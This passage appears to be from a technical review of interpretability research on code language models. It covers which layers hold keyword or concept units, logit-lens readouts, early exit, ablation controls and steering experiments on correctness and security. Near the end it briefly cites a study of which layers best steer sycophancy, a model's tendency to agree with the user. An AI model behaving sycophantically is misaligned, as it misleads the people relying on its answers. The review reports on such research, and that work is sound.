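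Comparing loops at different indentation gives better evidence that the form of the token matters. OpenCoder's tokenizer uses different tokens for an indented `for` and one at the start of a line, and their initial vectors are almost unrelated, with a cosine of 0.056. The two forms share only about half of their top keys, even though the construct is the same. Some of the difference may come from the surrounding code, since an indented loop is usually inside a function. The overlap was smaller at the first checkpoint, so training seems to bring the two forms closer together without merging them.

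Wilam also found overlap between constructs with similar purposes, such as the `del` statement and the function `delattr`, or `global` and `globals`. These pairs are spelled alike, so either shared tokens or shared meaning could explain the overlap.

All 24 layers had keys with high scores for loops, but the study does not identify a reliable peak. Leaving out the last layer changed which layer had the strongest response for 41% of constructs. The scores also depended on the prompts. Changing the mix of surrounding code typically altered the scores more than twice as much as drawing new prompts from the same mix. Bolukbasi and colleagues found a more severe form of this problem in BERT.

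Even a correct label may apply only to one version of a model. Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, followed the top keys for 169 constructs through two trillion tokens of OpenCoder's training. For every construct, the set of top keys was still changing at the last checkpoint. If PolyCoder behaves similarly, the loop key in layer 31 might not have remained a loop key if training had continued somewhat longer.

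## Do the last layers recognise concepts or prepare the next token?

A key that responds to loops in every form may still help predict the next token. Haider and colleagues described each unit by what activates its key, but one can also describe a unit by what its value adds to the residual stream.

The loop key in layer 31 of PolyCoder, for example, could recognise loop headers and promote the line break that usually follows their opening brace. Late keys would then respond to concepts, as Haider and colleagues claim, while also helping to prepare the output, as the middle-layer view holds.

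*Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024), a survey, suggests that a single layer may contain features for the input, for intermediate steps and for the output. It adds that researchers often interpret features in terms of the input when those features may concern the output.

Knowing what a component recognises is not enough to predict which tokens it promotes. In *Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models in Syntactic Code Completion*, Miller, Rai and Yao (2025) gave CodeLlama-7B lines with missing closing parentheses, such as `print(str(1`, and examined the model's attention heads, the parts of the attention step that work in parallel. Two late heads both track how many parentheses the line has already closed, but one promotes the number still missing, while the other always promotes exactly two, even when the line needs three or four.

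Layer 32 is the last layer of CodeGen-Mono, so the "loss" key there can affect the output only by changing the scores of the next token. A unit in layer 31 can still pass information to one later layer, and a unit in layer 14 can pass it to 18 later layers.

### Agreement with the final prediction

Haider and colleagues measured how often each feed-forward layer's top token matches the model's final prediction. They ran every prefix of every line in their dataset through the model and found each layer's top token by applying the logit lens to what that layer adds, instead of to the running total in the residual stream.

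| Part of the model | CodeGen-Mono (Python) | PolyCoder (Python, Go and Java) |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 to 7 layers | no agreement | a little |
| Up to layer 15 | no agreement | lower, but not zero |
| Layers 16 to 20 | a little at 16, then a drop | low |
| After layer 20 | gradual rise up to layer 28 or 29 | gradual rise up to layer 25 |
| Last layers | steep rise | steep rise, with similar values in the last few |

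The researchers conclude that the early layers are mainly "thinking" layers and that the later ones form the output. They attribute the difference between the models to whether they were trained on one language or several. However, CodeGen-Mono had also trained on six languages before it specialised in Python, and two models are too few to identify the cause.

CodeGen-Mono's mathematics key is in layer 14, where no layer output matches the prediction, so it probably does not promote the next token directly. The image key is in layer 26, where agreement with the prediction is gradually rising. The loop and loss keys are in layers 31 and 32, where agreement is highest, so they are the most likely to prepare output as well as recognise concepts.

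This is only indirect evidence about individual keys, because a layer's output combines many values. In every layer of the English language model that Geva and colleagues studied, the layer's top token matched none of the individual values' top tokens for at least 68% of inputs.

Low agreement also does not mean that a layer contributes nothing to the prediction. Suppose the model has just read `np.` and a layer changes the scores of three possible next tokens:

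| Token | Score before | Layer adds | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| `array` | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| `zeros` | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| `mean` | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The layer changes the prediction from `zeros` to `array`, but its own top token is `mean`. If the model finally predicts `array`, the test counts this layer as disagreeing. Geva and colleagues found that when a feed-forward layer changed the top prediction, the new prediction rarely matched the layer's own top token. When they applied the lens to the residual stream, its top token already matched the final prediction for about a third of inputs in the bottom few layers.

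### Short and long contexts

In a second test, Haider and colleagues varied the length of the context, from 1 to 89 tokens for CodeGen-Mono and from 1 to 184 or 188 for PolyCoder. With a short context, even the first layers sometimes agreed with the final prediction. With a longer context, only layers after about layer 18 agreed with it in CodeGen-Mono. PolyCoder also had some agreement around layers 4 to 6 at every length.

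Their explanation is that the model can often continue a short context by completing a keyword or an n-gram, a short sequence of tokens that often occur together. After `import numpy`, for example, `as np` is so common that matching the sequence is enough. A longer context requires more understanding of meaning, which they found mostly in the keys of later layers.

Geva and colleagues' results fit this explanation. In the cases where a single value had the same top token as its layer, 43% of the inputs had fewer than five tokens, and 60% of the predicted tokens were very common words, such as "the" or "of". Individual units therefore seem able to store frequent short patterns.

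But the context test measures agreement with the model's own output, although Haider and colleagues sometimes describe this as correct prediction. Given only one or two tokens, the whole model may predict a common continuation, which an early layer can easily match.

Context length is also confounded with position in the line, because every context starts at the beginning of a line. The longest contexts must come from unusual lines, perhaps long lists of data, because most lines are far shorter. A better test would have the model predict the same token several times, with more of the preceding code removed each time.

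### Keywords in the second half of the model

Kargaran and colleagues applied the logit lens to the residual stream of CodeLlama-7B and Llama-3.1-8B while the models translated programs between seven languages. Each prompt contained four short example translations, followed by the program to translate. The researchers supplied the correct translation up to each point so that one mistake could not affect later predictions. At every layer, they checked whether the ten highest-ranked tokens were English words or keywords from 22 programming languages, counting the names of built-in functions as keywords.

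In the first half of the layers, all these tokens had probabilities near zero. From about layer 15, English words and programming keywords became much more probable and at first overtook the expected token. The expected token then passed them, and their probabilities fell. The expected token's probability rose gradually in CodeLlama, while in Llama-3.1 much of the rise came in the top three layers.

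In one example, CodeLlama translated a Java `for` loop into Rust, which writes a range of numbers with two dots, as in `0..10`. The intermediate layers produced words such as `range`, `until` and `interval` where the dots belong. None of these is a keyword in Java or Rust, but all are close in meaning to the dots.

The keywords that the lens shows in layer 20 are different from the ones that early keys detect. A key in layer 1 becomes active because the input contains a particular token. The lens shows `range` because the vector at that position is close to the output vector for `range`, whether or not the word occurs in the code. `range` may be a token the model might output, or only the nearest word for what the vector represents. Keywords in layer 20 are therefore compatible with a shift from keywords to concepts, and a group like `range`, `until` and `interval` even supports one.

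An early layer can easily detect a `for` that is already in the input, but predicting a `for` as the next token may take every layer. In *LayerSkip*, Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) used the logit lens at every layer while Llama 1 7B completed a Python function. The model needed all 32 layers to predict the `for` at the start of a loop. The prediction `range` appeared at layer 7, disappeared between layers 22 and 26, and then returned.

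Kargaran and colleagues' categories call for some caution. The English dictionary is much larger than any keyword list, so more tokens will match it by chance. C++ and C#, which have some of the largest keyword lists, were also among the languages that appeared most often. However, the output language ranked first among the programming languages, and the input language had less influence. This suggests that these layers are already preparing the translation while their vectors are still close to words from other languages.

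### How many tokens the first layers can predict

Early exit saves computation by producing a token from an intermediate layer and skipping the rest. To find out how much it could save in code completion, Sun, Du and colleagues (2024), in *When Neural Code Completion Models Size up the Situation*, took a 12-layer GPT-2 model that they had trained further on Java. They trained a separate linear classifier to predict the next token from each intermediate layer and recorded the first layer that got it right. The published shares add up to 98%:

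| First layer with the correct token | Share of tokens |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.4% |
| 2 to 5 | 9.0% |
| 6 to 11 | 19.2% |
| 12 | 0.9% |
| none | 14.5% |

More than half of the tokens were predictable from layer 1, while Haider and colleagues found no agreement in the first 15 layers of CodeGen-Mono. The models differ, and so do the methods used to read them. A trained classifier can adapt to the layer it reads, unlike the logit lens.

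*One Size Does Not Fit All* (Kaplan, 2026) found that the choice of readout can make a large difference. At layer 12 of the 24-layer model Qwen2.5-0.5B, a readout trained on prose produced an acceptable token only 16.5% of the time on code, compared with 62.2% for one trained on code. Much of the information was present at that layer, but the prose-trained readout missed it. Low agreement under the logit lens is therefore weak evidence that early layers are only "thinking".

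Sun and colleagues' figures are an upper limit on what early exit could achieve. A correct guess at layer 1 counts even if layer 2 would have changed it. Java also contains many brackets and semicolons that are easy to predict. When the researchers trained another classifier to decide when to stop, their models skipped an average of only 1.7 of 16 layers with little loss of quality.

Newer models seem to settle on a token in later layers. Kaplan found that the 28-layer Qwen2.5-1.5B could produce 29.3% of tokens in Python completion from layer 14, when 90% of these early tokens were required to be among the full model's most probable choices. In *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) compared several generations of models on four sets of tasks, including Python programming. Intermediate predictions in Llama 2 7B became similar to the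 final one earlier and more gradually than in Llama 3 8B, where most of the change came near the end. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026) also reports that tokens settle late in most of the six models it examined.

Miller and colleagues used 168 prompts to study how CodeLlama predicts closing parentheses, numbering its 32 layers from 0. When the next token had to be two closing parentheses, it typically entered the model's top ten predictions at layer 18 (relative depth 0.59) and reached first place at layer 25 (0.81). Three or four parentheses reached first place only in the final layers. Even a syntax rule that a parser applies mechanically can therefore take most of the model's layers, perhaps because the model has to count the parentheses still open.

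The few tokens that need the late layers can determine whether an answer is right. In Kaplan's arithmetic example, Qwen2.5-1.5B could produce 96.4% of tokens early under the same requirement. Yet three models that each solved all 60 test problems using every layer solved only 10 to 28 with early exit. If code behaves similarly, the late layers may matter most for a few choices, such as which variable to use, while earlier layers have already settled the punctuation around them.

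### From features to predictions

These findings fit a general account of language models in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024), which deleted and swapped layers and observed the effects. It proposes four overlapping stages:

1. Early layers combine pieces of words into larger units.
2. The next layers build features from the context. Probes become more accurate, but the model makes little progress towards the next token.
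3. Later layers turn these features into candidate tokens.
4. The last layers sharpen the prediction by removing features that no longer help. More of their neurons suppress tokens than promote them.

The first stage, joining word pieces, probably matters more for names than for keywords, which are usually already single tokens. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) found that this happens mainly in the first 6% to 30% of layers in twelve models tested on English text.

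If the account applies to code, concepts form mainly in the middle layers, and later units use them to choose tokens. Late keys could then respond to loops or images because these help predict the next token. Yin and colleagues explained the late recovery of syntax-tree accuracy in a similar way. The account remains a hypothesis, and its boundaries may differ between models as much as the bands of concept layers do.

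### What should the array key write?

PolyCoder's key for "declarations with arrays", number 5533 in layer 31, shows how to test this on a single unit. All three of the triggers that Haider and colleagues print for it create an array and use `dtype=` to set the type of its elements, as in `expected_y_min = np.array([3.0, 14.0], dtype=float)`. If the unit prepares output, its value should promote whatever usually follows the point where the key is most active:

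| Key most active after | Token the value should promote |
|---|---|
| `np.array([3.0, 14.0],` | `dtype` |
| `np.array([3.0, 14.0], dtype=` | the start of a type, such as `float` or `np` |
| the complete line | a line break |

Haider and colleagues do not say which position applies. Some of their other triggers, such as `self.rng.randn(`, break off mid-line, so the printed text may end where the key was most active. If so, the value should promote a line break rather than `dtype`.

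Suppose the key is most active after the comma. At that point, `dtype` and a line break each have a score of 2, and `copy`, another possible argument, has a score of 1. If these are the only three candidate tokens, `dtype` has a probability of 42%. If the unit adds 2.4 to the score of `dtype` alone, that probability rises to 89%. If it adds 2.4 to all three scores, the probability stays at 42%, so the unit has no direct effect on the choice.

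A unit that only recognises arrays should have no special tendency to promote the next token. Its value might instead promote words for what the model has already read, such as `array` and `zeros`. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) measures this kind of overlap in sparse autoencoder features. It takes the tokens that activate a feature most strongly and calculates the share that the feature also promotes under the logit lens. A high score suggests that the feature describes the input. The array unit's value might also promote no recognisable token and affect the prediction only through its effect on layer 32.

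The test needs a comparison with other values in layer 31, since many of them might promote a token as common as a line break. It should also include the tokens with the lowest scores, because a unit can prepare output by suppressing the alternatives.

Geva and colleagues ran a version of this test on English. For each unit, they took the input that most activated the key and checked whether the value's top token was the next word in the text. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10, but from layer 11 the match rate rose to 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% for random guessing. Semantic patterns also began to outnumber shallow ones at about this depth, so keys that respond to meaning and values that predict the next word become more common in roughly the same layers.

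The match rate is still low, partly because the test counts only one trigger and one token per unit. Some of the clearest matches come from fixed phrases. One value in layer 15 promotes "part", which follows 92% of its key's top 50 triggers, including "owing in large". A unit near the output can therefore promote the next word without responding to anything abstract.

Nobody appears to have published this comparison of keys and values for a code model. Haider and colleagues collected the triggers and converted layer outputs into tokens, but did not compare a key's triggers with its own value. Miller and colleagues came closest by measuring how much each attention and feed-forward step favoured the correct number of parentheses over a wrong one. Both helped, but attention contributed more, so even a full test of the feed-forward values would miss part of how late layers prepare the output.

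## Does the model use what is found at each depth?

A unit can respond reliably to a concept and have almost no effect on what the model writes. For example, a key that responds to loops might have a value close to zero, or a later layer might cancel what the unit adds. Trigger examples, probes and similarity scores cannot detect this, because they leave the model's computation unchanged. Researchers therefore intervene, either by ablation or by steering, which adds a chosen vector to the residual stream while the model runs.

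### What a sound ablation needs

Suppose a researcher switches off 1,000 units that respond to loops. Besides a control with as many random units, the experiment needs an unrelated task, to show whether the damage is specific to loops. With invented numbers, the result might look like this:

| Units switched off | Accuracy on loops | Accuracy on other code | Extra fall on loops |
|---|---|---|---|
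| none | 60% | 60% | – |
| 1,000 loop units | 40% | 57% | 20 − 3 = 17 points |
| 1,000 random units | 55% | 56% | 5 − 4 = 1 point |

The effect specific to the loop units is 17 − 1 = 16 points. Without the random set, we couldn't rule out that any damage would affect loops more than other code.

The random set should also match the chosen one in more than size, since some parts of a model matter more than others. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026), a study of the few neurons a language model cannot work without, drew random neurons separately within each type of module. For a claim about depth, the two sets should have the same number of units in each layer. If most of the loop units are in layer 31 and the random units are spread over the whole model, a difference in their effects could come from the layer alone.

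Testing the units on the examples used to select them also makes an effect more likely. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) avoided this by selecting neurons with one reasoning task and measuring the damage only on others, since an effect on the original task would be trivial. In code, one could select units with `for` loops and test them on `while` loops, where a drop in performance would be hard to attribute to the keyword `for`.

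### Switching off the keys for an API

Haider and colleagues compared a target task with an unrelated one but reported no results for a random set of keys. For each API, they selected the keys whose top 50 triggers included the API's name and set the weights of those keys to zero. They then measured how often the model predicted the correct next token.

The target task used 10,000 lines that contain the API. In Python and Go, the model had to predict the token right after the name, such as `array` after `np.`. In Java, it had to predict the method name itself. The unrelated task used 10,000 lines without the API.

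| Model and language | API | Accuracy on the API | Fall | Accuracy on other code | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-Mono, Python | `np.` | 61.06 → 41.07 | 19.99 | 61.53 → 58.10 | 3.43 |
| CodeGen-Mono, Python | `torch.` | 59.32 → 48.36 | 10.96 | 61.74 → 60.70 | 1.04 |
| PolyCoder, Python | `np.` | 55.19 → 41.26 | 13.93 | 80.18 → 76.18 | 4.00 |
| PolyCoder, Python | `torch.` | 54.61 → 34.77 | 19.84 | 79.92 → 77.38 | 2.54 |
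| PolyCoder, Go | `log.` | 69.23 → 62.13 | 7.10 | 71.52 → 70.60 | 0.92 |
| PolyCoder, Go | `time.` | 67.23 → 35.42 | 31.81 | 71.52 → 64.56 | 6.96 |
| PolyCoder, Java | `.equals(` | 75.59 → 63.09 | 12.50 | 79.91 → 77.87 | 2.04 |
| PolyCoder, Java | `.get(` | 47.67 → 23.52 | 24.15 | 79.77 → 68.87 | 10.90 |

The falls are in percentage points, calculated from the accuracies. For `torch.` in PolyCoder, Haider and colleagues report a fall of 4.0 points on other code, but their accuracies give a fall of 2.54 points.

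In all eight cases, accuracy fell 2 to 11 times as much on the API as on other code. Haider and colleagues conclude that the model's knowledge is localized and that editing it does little harm elsewhere. This understates the harm for `.get(`, where the model lost about one in seven of its correct predictions on other code.

The missing random set matters because the experiment may have removed a large part of the model. Haider and colleagues' filter for `np.` in CodeGen-Mono matched about 35% of all keys, yet they suggest that accuracy did not fall to zero partly because they switched off only a small percentage. They say they spared polysemantic keys but don't explain how they identified them among so many, so it is unclear how many keys they switched off.

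Losing random neurons on that scale can severely impair a model. In *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored zero on all four benchmarks after losing a random set of nearly 10% of its neurons. CodeGen-Mono might tolerate more damage, because predicting one token is easier than solving a benchmark problem, but measuring how much would require testing it with a random set of the same size removed.

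Predicting what follows `np.` is also harder than predicting ordinary code, because the model has to choose among hundreds of functions, while ordinary code contains many brackets and line endings that are easy to predict. General damage to the model would probably affect the numpy predictions more, even if the missing keys had no special connection with numpy.

Haider and colleagues switched off the keys in all layers at once, so even with a random control, the drop could come entirely from the first eight layers or entirely from the last eight.

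The experiment is also weak evidence about concepts, because the researchers chose the keys by the API's name. The filter for `time.` should have selected PolyCoder's layer 15 key for the string `time.Duration`, which they did not regard as semantic. Removing a detector of that string could make `Duration` harder to predict after `time.` without affecting any concept of time. A better test would use programs that import numpy under its full name and have the model continue `numpy.`. Removing keys should make that prediction worse only if they respond to the library and not just to the string `np`.

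### One layer at a time

Wilam's study comparing Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B includes an ablation that addresses depth, but only for Qwen and Python. Wilam switched off the units that respond to a construct but not to its keyword alone, one layer at a time. The target task was a set of prompts with the construct, and the unrelated task was a set of checker prompts. The control was a random set of units of equal size.

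The result for `import` shows how the double comparison works. Wilam measured the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the expected token. Turning off 72 import units in layer 21 lowered this value by 0.054 more on real imports than on checker prompts. Turning off 72 random units lowered it by 0.007 more, so the effect specific to the import units is 0.047, which is small. If nothing changed on the checker prompts, a fall of 0.054 would lower a probability of 50% to 47.4%.

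| Construct | Units | Layer | Chosen units | Random units | Difference | Wilam's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Import | 72 | 21 | −0.054 | −0.007 | −0.047 | passes |
| Try | 473 | 20 | −0.053 | +0.066 | −0.119 | passes |
| While | 299 | 19 | −0.051 | +0.042 | −0.093 | passes |
| Assert | 176 | 18 | −0.032 | +0.004 | −0.036 | passes |
| FunctionDef | 86 | 20 | −0.018 | −0.009 | −0.009 | marginal |
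| For | 44 | 21 | −0.015 | −0.001 | −0.014 | marginal |
| Break | 362 | 19 | −0.032 | −0.066 | +0.034 | fails |

A negative number means more damage to the construct than to the bare keyword. For Break, the random units had twice the effect of the chosen ones. Wilam attributes this to `break` being a rare token, which the model predicts from the general context instead of through units specific to it.

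Try and While have the largest differences, but roughly half of each comes from the random set. For the three constructs with the most units, the random values are 0.042 to 0.066 above or below zero. The chosen units for Try and While had effects of about the same size, so another random draw could give a quite different result. For the smaller sets, the random values stay within 0.01 of zero, which makes Import and Assert more convincing, although their reliability is also hard to judge with only one random value per construct.

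Wilam also reports each construct at the layer where the effect was largest. The largest of 28 noisy values, one per layer, will often look impressive by chance. A fair control would also report the random units at the layer where their effect was largest.

The largest effects for all seven constructs are in layers 18 to 21 (relative depth 0.64 to 0.75), close to the peak in Qwen's concept fraction at about layer 19. Wilam treats this match as causal evidence for where the constructs are. But the same threshold determined which units to switch off, and switching off fewer than about 20 units had no measurable effect. A layer with few units above the threshold could therefore look unimportant even if the model relies on it.

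Wilam's probes could still distinguish constructs from keywords where ablation had no effect. Either the model does not use that information, or it relies on units below the threshold.

Wilam did not test DeepSeek. Wilam says a test would have to switch off several layers together because the model's units build up gradually, without a clear peak. DeepSeek's early peak at layers 6 and 7 therefore has no causal support so far.

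Research on general language models also suggests that the layer where a concept is clearest is not necessarily the layer where it matters most. *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026) describes a pilot test that removed the direction associated with a concept from a single layer in each of 28 models. In 27 of them, the direction affected the next token. But removing it where the concept was most distinct had no more effect than removing it at matched control layers.

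### Larger sets in OpenCoder

Wilam's later study of OpenCoder-1.5B found larger effects by removing many more units. For each construct, the study switched off the 5% of keys that responded most strongly to that construct, or 7,373 keys across all 24 layers. It then measured the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. The test covered 16 constructs with positions where Python's grammar restricts what comes next, such as the colon after `for x in y`.

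Removing a construct's own keys raised the loss by a median of 0.40 more than removing random sets of keys did. A difference of that size means the correct token was about two-thirds as likely as after random removal. The loss rose by more than the random average for 14 of the 16 constructs. For Try, the difference was 5.95, which makes the correct token almost 400 times less likely than after random removal.

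Wilam also compared each construct with 320 random sets, a stricter test than the single control used for Qwen. Eight of the 16 constructs had a larger effect than every random set. The evidence that such keys matter is therefore stronger for the constructs as a group than for any particular one.

A comparison with random sets of keys is not enough to show that the damage is specific to the construct being tested. The selected keys tend to respond strongly to many constructs, so removing them may harm Python prediction in general. Measuring the loss on other constructs would help to separate specific damage from general damage. The study also does not show which depth matters, because it switched off keys in every layer at once.

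The same test at earlier points in training gave median differences of 0.06 after 4 billion tokens and 0.25 after 84 billion. The model therefore came to depend more on the current keys, even though its loss at these positions hardly improved after 84 billion tokens.

Wilam then took the keys selected at 84 billion tokens and removed them from the final model. The median difference was only 0.14, with too little evidence to distinguish it from the effect of random sets. Only 14% of the old keys were still in the current set. A key's importance, like its label, may therefore apply only to one version of a model.

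### Active units and important units

Yin and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that strongly active neurons are not necessarily important. They selected language-specific neurons in Llama-3.1-8B in two ways, then switched them off and had the model solve programming problems.

Their first method, called LAPE, considers only activity. It measures how often each neuron is active in each language and selects those whose activity is concentrated in a few languages. Yin and colleagues' own method, PLS, also uses the gradient, which is how strongly the loss responds to a small change in the neuron's activity. The score of neuron n for language L is

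PLS(n, L) = average of |activity| × |gradient| over programs in L

A neuron with an activity of 4 and a gradient of 0.01 scores 0.04. One with an activity of 0.5 and a gradient of 0.4 scores 0.2, so it ranks higher despite being much less active. To count as specific to a language, a neuron must score at least 1.5 times as high in that language as in any other.

The percentages below are relative changes in the share of problems that the model solved within three attempts, in the language that the neurons were supposed to serve:

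| Language | Neurons chosen by activity | Change | Neurons chosen by activity × gradient | Change | Change with as many random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 2,549 | −3.6% | 2,290 | −85.9% | −34.6% |
| Java | 1,693 | +4.3% | 1,008 | −44.4% | +3.7% |
| Python | 2,752 | −7.7% | 4,656 | −82.9% | −18.4% |
| Go | 1,260 | −2.6% | 315 | −87.7% | −5.3% |
| JavaScript | 1,994 | +15.2% | 1,148 | −43.3% | −1.5% |

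The last column is for the sets chosen by activity and gradient. For Python, this set is larger than the one chosen by activity alone, which exaggerates the contrast. But size cannot explain the results for Go, where 315 neurons chosen with the gradient had far more effect than 1,260 chosen by activity alone.

Switching off the neurons attributed to Python based on their activity reduced performance by 7.7% on Python, 36.4% on JavaScript and 20.3% on Java. Performance fell less on Python than on any of the other four languages. Even the 7.7% drop could be noise, since switching off 315 random neurons improved performance on Java by 8.6%.

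The gradient method has a built-in advantage in ablations because it selects neurons by activity times gradient, which approximates how much the loss would change if a neuron were set to zero. The result was still not guaranteed, because solving whole problems is a different test from predicting the tokens of existing programs.

Neurons can also be important for Python without being specific to it. Intervening on the 4,656 neurons chosen with the gradient reduced Llama's JavaScript performance by 77.6%, compared with 8.9% for random neurons. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, intervening on the Python neurons hardly affected JavaScript performance (−1.2%). Whether a set of neurons looks specific therefore depends on the model and on which unrelated tasks the researcher tests.

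Labels based on activity have the same weakness. Haider and colleagues' trigger lists and Wilam's thresholds show when a unit is active, not how much the model relies on it. The loop key in layer 31 of PolyCoder could be correctly labeled but have little influence, while less active keys elsewhere determine how the model continues a loop. If many concept keys in the later layers have little influence, counting them would overstate those layers' share of the model's use of concepts. Weighting each key by its gradient could place the change from keywords to concepts at a different depth.

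### Predicting and steering correct code

Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for a more abstract property: whether the program a model is about to write will work. They gave Gemma-2-2b, a general model with 26 layers, short Python problems with three test cases each. They recorded the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, before the model wrote any code, and broke it down into sparse autoencoder features.

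From all layers, they selected the features that best distinguished problems the model went on to solve from those it failed. They chose two for prediction and two for steering:

| Purpose of the feature | Layer |
|---|---|
| predict correct code | 16 |
| predict incorrect code | 19 |
| steer towards correct code | 16 |
| steer towards incorrect code | 25 |

Each of these layers is only where the top feature was found in a search through thousands of features per layer. They are all in the last two-fifths of the model, which seems to support the idea that concepts appear late, but the results do not show how much worse the best features in other layers were, or whether steering would have worked better there. *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control* (2026) instead proposes choosing the layer by how well steering works there. It adds a direction for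 a language or library at each layer in turn and compares the results on validation prompts.

Tahimic and Cheng report that the feature in layer 19 predicts errors reliably, with an F1 score of 0.821. F1 combines precision, the share of error warnings that are right, with recall, the share of errors that the feature catches:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.703 × 0.985 / (0.703 + 0.985) ≈ 0.82

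But the model solved only 29.9% of the problems, so a rule that always predicts failure would match the feature's F1 of about 0.82, with a precision of 0.701 and a recall of 1. A fairer measure is how often the feature ranks a failed problem above a solved one. It did so only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The high failure rate also weakens the claim that models represent errors better than correctness. The feature for correct code had an F1 of only 0.504, but always predicting success would give 0.46. That feature and the one for errors ranked problems about equally well.

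Steering gave clearer evidence of an effect, though not a useful one. Tahimic and Cheng added the direction for correct code to the residual stream:

x_steered = x + 29d

Here d is the feature's direction, and 29 is the strength that corrected the most programs in a calibration set. Steering fixed 4.04% of the wrong programs and broke 14.66% of the correct ones. These percentages match 11 of 272 and 17 of 116, so the number of correct programs would have fallen from 116 to 110. Tahimic and Cheng therefore recommend steering only when the model is likely to make an error, but their predictor does not identify those cases well.

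Steering towards incorrect code failed because it broke the model's output. The search selected a strength of 287, at which the model began repeating the digit 8. Steering with a control feature at that strength also ruined the output, so the damage is not evidence for or against a representation of incorrect code.

A steering control should have the same strength as the vector under test, as in *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026). That study steered Llama-3.1-8B towards secure code and compared the result with five random vectors of the same strength. The share of programs that were both working and secure was 49.7% without steering, 52.9% with it and 49.0% with the random vectors. Among working programs, steering hardly changed the share that were secure, from 61.5% to 61.9%. The vector may therefore have improved the code in general more than its security.

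Tahimic and Cheng also ran the reverse experiment, changing the model's weights so that no layer could write the direction for correct code into the residual stream. This broke 83.6% of the programs that had been right, compared with 19.0% when they did the same to a control feature from layer 1. This large difference shows that the model needs the direction to write code.

It is less certain that the direction represents correctness. The modified model often produced only comments or nothing, and the direction mainly promotes formatting tokens, such as spaces and tabs. Removing it may have taken away the model's ability to begin a program rather than its ability to distinguish correct programs from incorrect ones. The control is also from a very different depth, and the model may hardly use it. A better comparison would remove other layer 16 directions that the model uses just as much, and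 test the result on ordinary English as well as code.

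## Finding the change of regime in a particular model

Anyone who wants to study or edit how a model handles loops has to decide which layers to examine. Published depths for the shift from keywords to concepts range from about a fifth to three-quarters of the way through the model, so a depth found in one model may not apply to another.

### The published depths

| Model | Number of layers | Measure | Layers found | Relative depth | Source |
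|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-Mono | 32 | labels of selected keys | keywords up to 7, broader labels from 11 | 0.22 and 0.34 | Haider and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | high similarity between equivalent programs, low accuracy on syntax | 8–15 | 0.25–0.47 | Yin and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 64 | the same | 31–43 | 0.48–0.67 | Yin and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 28 | highest concept fraction | 17–19 | 0.61–0.68 | Wilam |
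| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 32 | highest concept fraction | 6–7 | 0.19–0.22 | Wilam |
| OpenAI's sparse Python model | 8 | highest concept fraction for single-statement constructs | 5, counted from 0 | 0.75 | Wilam |
| CodeLlama-7B | 32 | best prediction of problem tags | about 16–19 | 0.5–0.6 | *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 28 | best prediction of problem tags | about 14–17 | 0.5–0.6 | *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* |

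The layer counts for the two Qwen models come from the *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (2024), and the count for CodeLlama comes from the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025). Some studies report one more layer because they count the input vectors as layer 0. If Wilam numbers the layers of Qwen and DeepSeek from 0, as in the sparse model, their relative depths are 0.03 to 0.04 higher than the table shows.

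Averaging the rows would be a mistake because they measure different things. The CodeGen row marks where one kind of key gives way to another, while most of the other rows mark where some score is highest. If concept units overtake keyword units and then keep increasing, the peak comes later than the changeover, so the two kinds of study would give different results even for the same model.

The two ranges for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B overlap only at layer 17. The location of the peak also depends on the construct. In the sparse model, the group that includes `for` loops has its highest concept fraction at layer 6 instead of layer 5, which moves the peak from a relative depth of 0.75 to 0.88. Averaging across models can also produce a depth that fits none of them. The middle of Wilam's ranges for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek is about 0.43, and neither model peaks near that depth.

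### Does relative depth carry over?

The best evidence that it does comes from Wolfram and Schein (2025), *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*. They compared 24 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. For each of 2,048 web texts, they listed the ten others with the most similar vectors at each layer, then measured how much these lists overlapped between layers of different models.

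For one text, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B shared seven of their ten neighbours. Two random lists would share 0.05 neighbours on average. Layers 10 and 30 of Llama shared none. Across all the models, the overlap was generally highest between layers at proportionally similar depths.

This suggests that models go through similar stages in the same order, but the depth of each stage can differ between models. Wolfram and Schein describe the progression as "stretched and squeezed" to fit each model. In their example, layer 10 of Llama is at a relative depth of 0.31, while layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, which has 42 layers, is at 0.48. The shared neighbours also may not reflect a concept, since many of the texts in this example end with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter.

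The same method could test Wilam's surprising result for DeepSeek by running the same programs through both models and finding which DeepSeek layers have neighbours most like those of Qwen's layers 17 to 19. If layers 6 and 7 match best, DeepSeek probably does reach that stage much earlier. If the best match is around layers 19 to 22, at the same relative depth as in Qwen, Wilam's fixed threshold becomes a more likely explanation for the early peak.

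Steering experiments are another reason to measure each model separately. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) tested which layers work best for changing behaviours such as sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. The best layers were 11 to 13 in Llama 2, 12 to 16 in Llama 3.1 and 13 to 15 in Mistral, at relative depths of roughly 0.35 to 0.52. In a Qwen2.5 model with 28 layers, they were 17 to 19, or 0.63 to 0.70.

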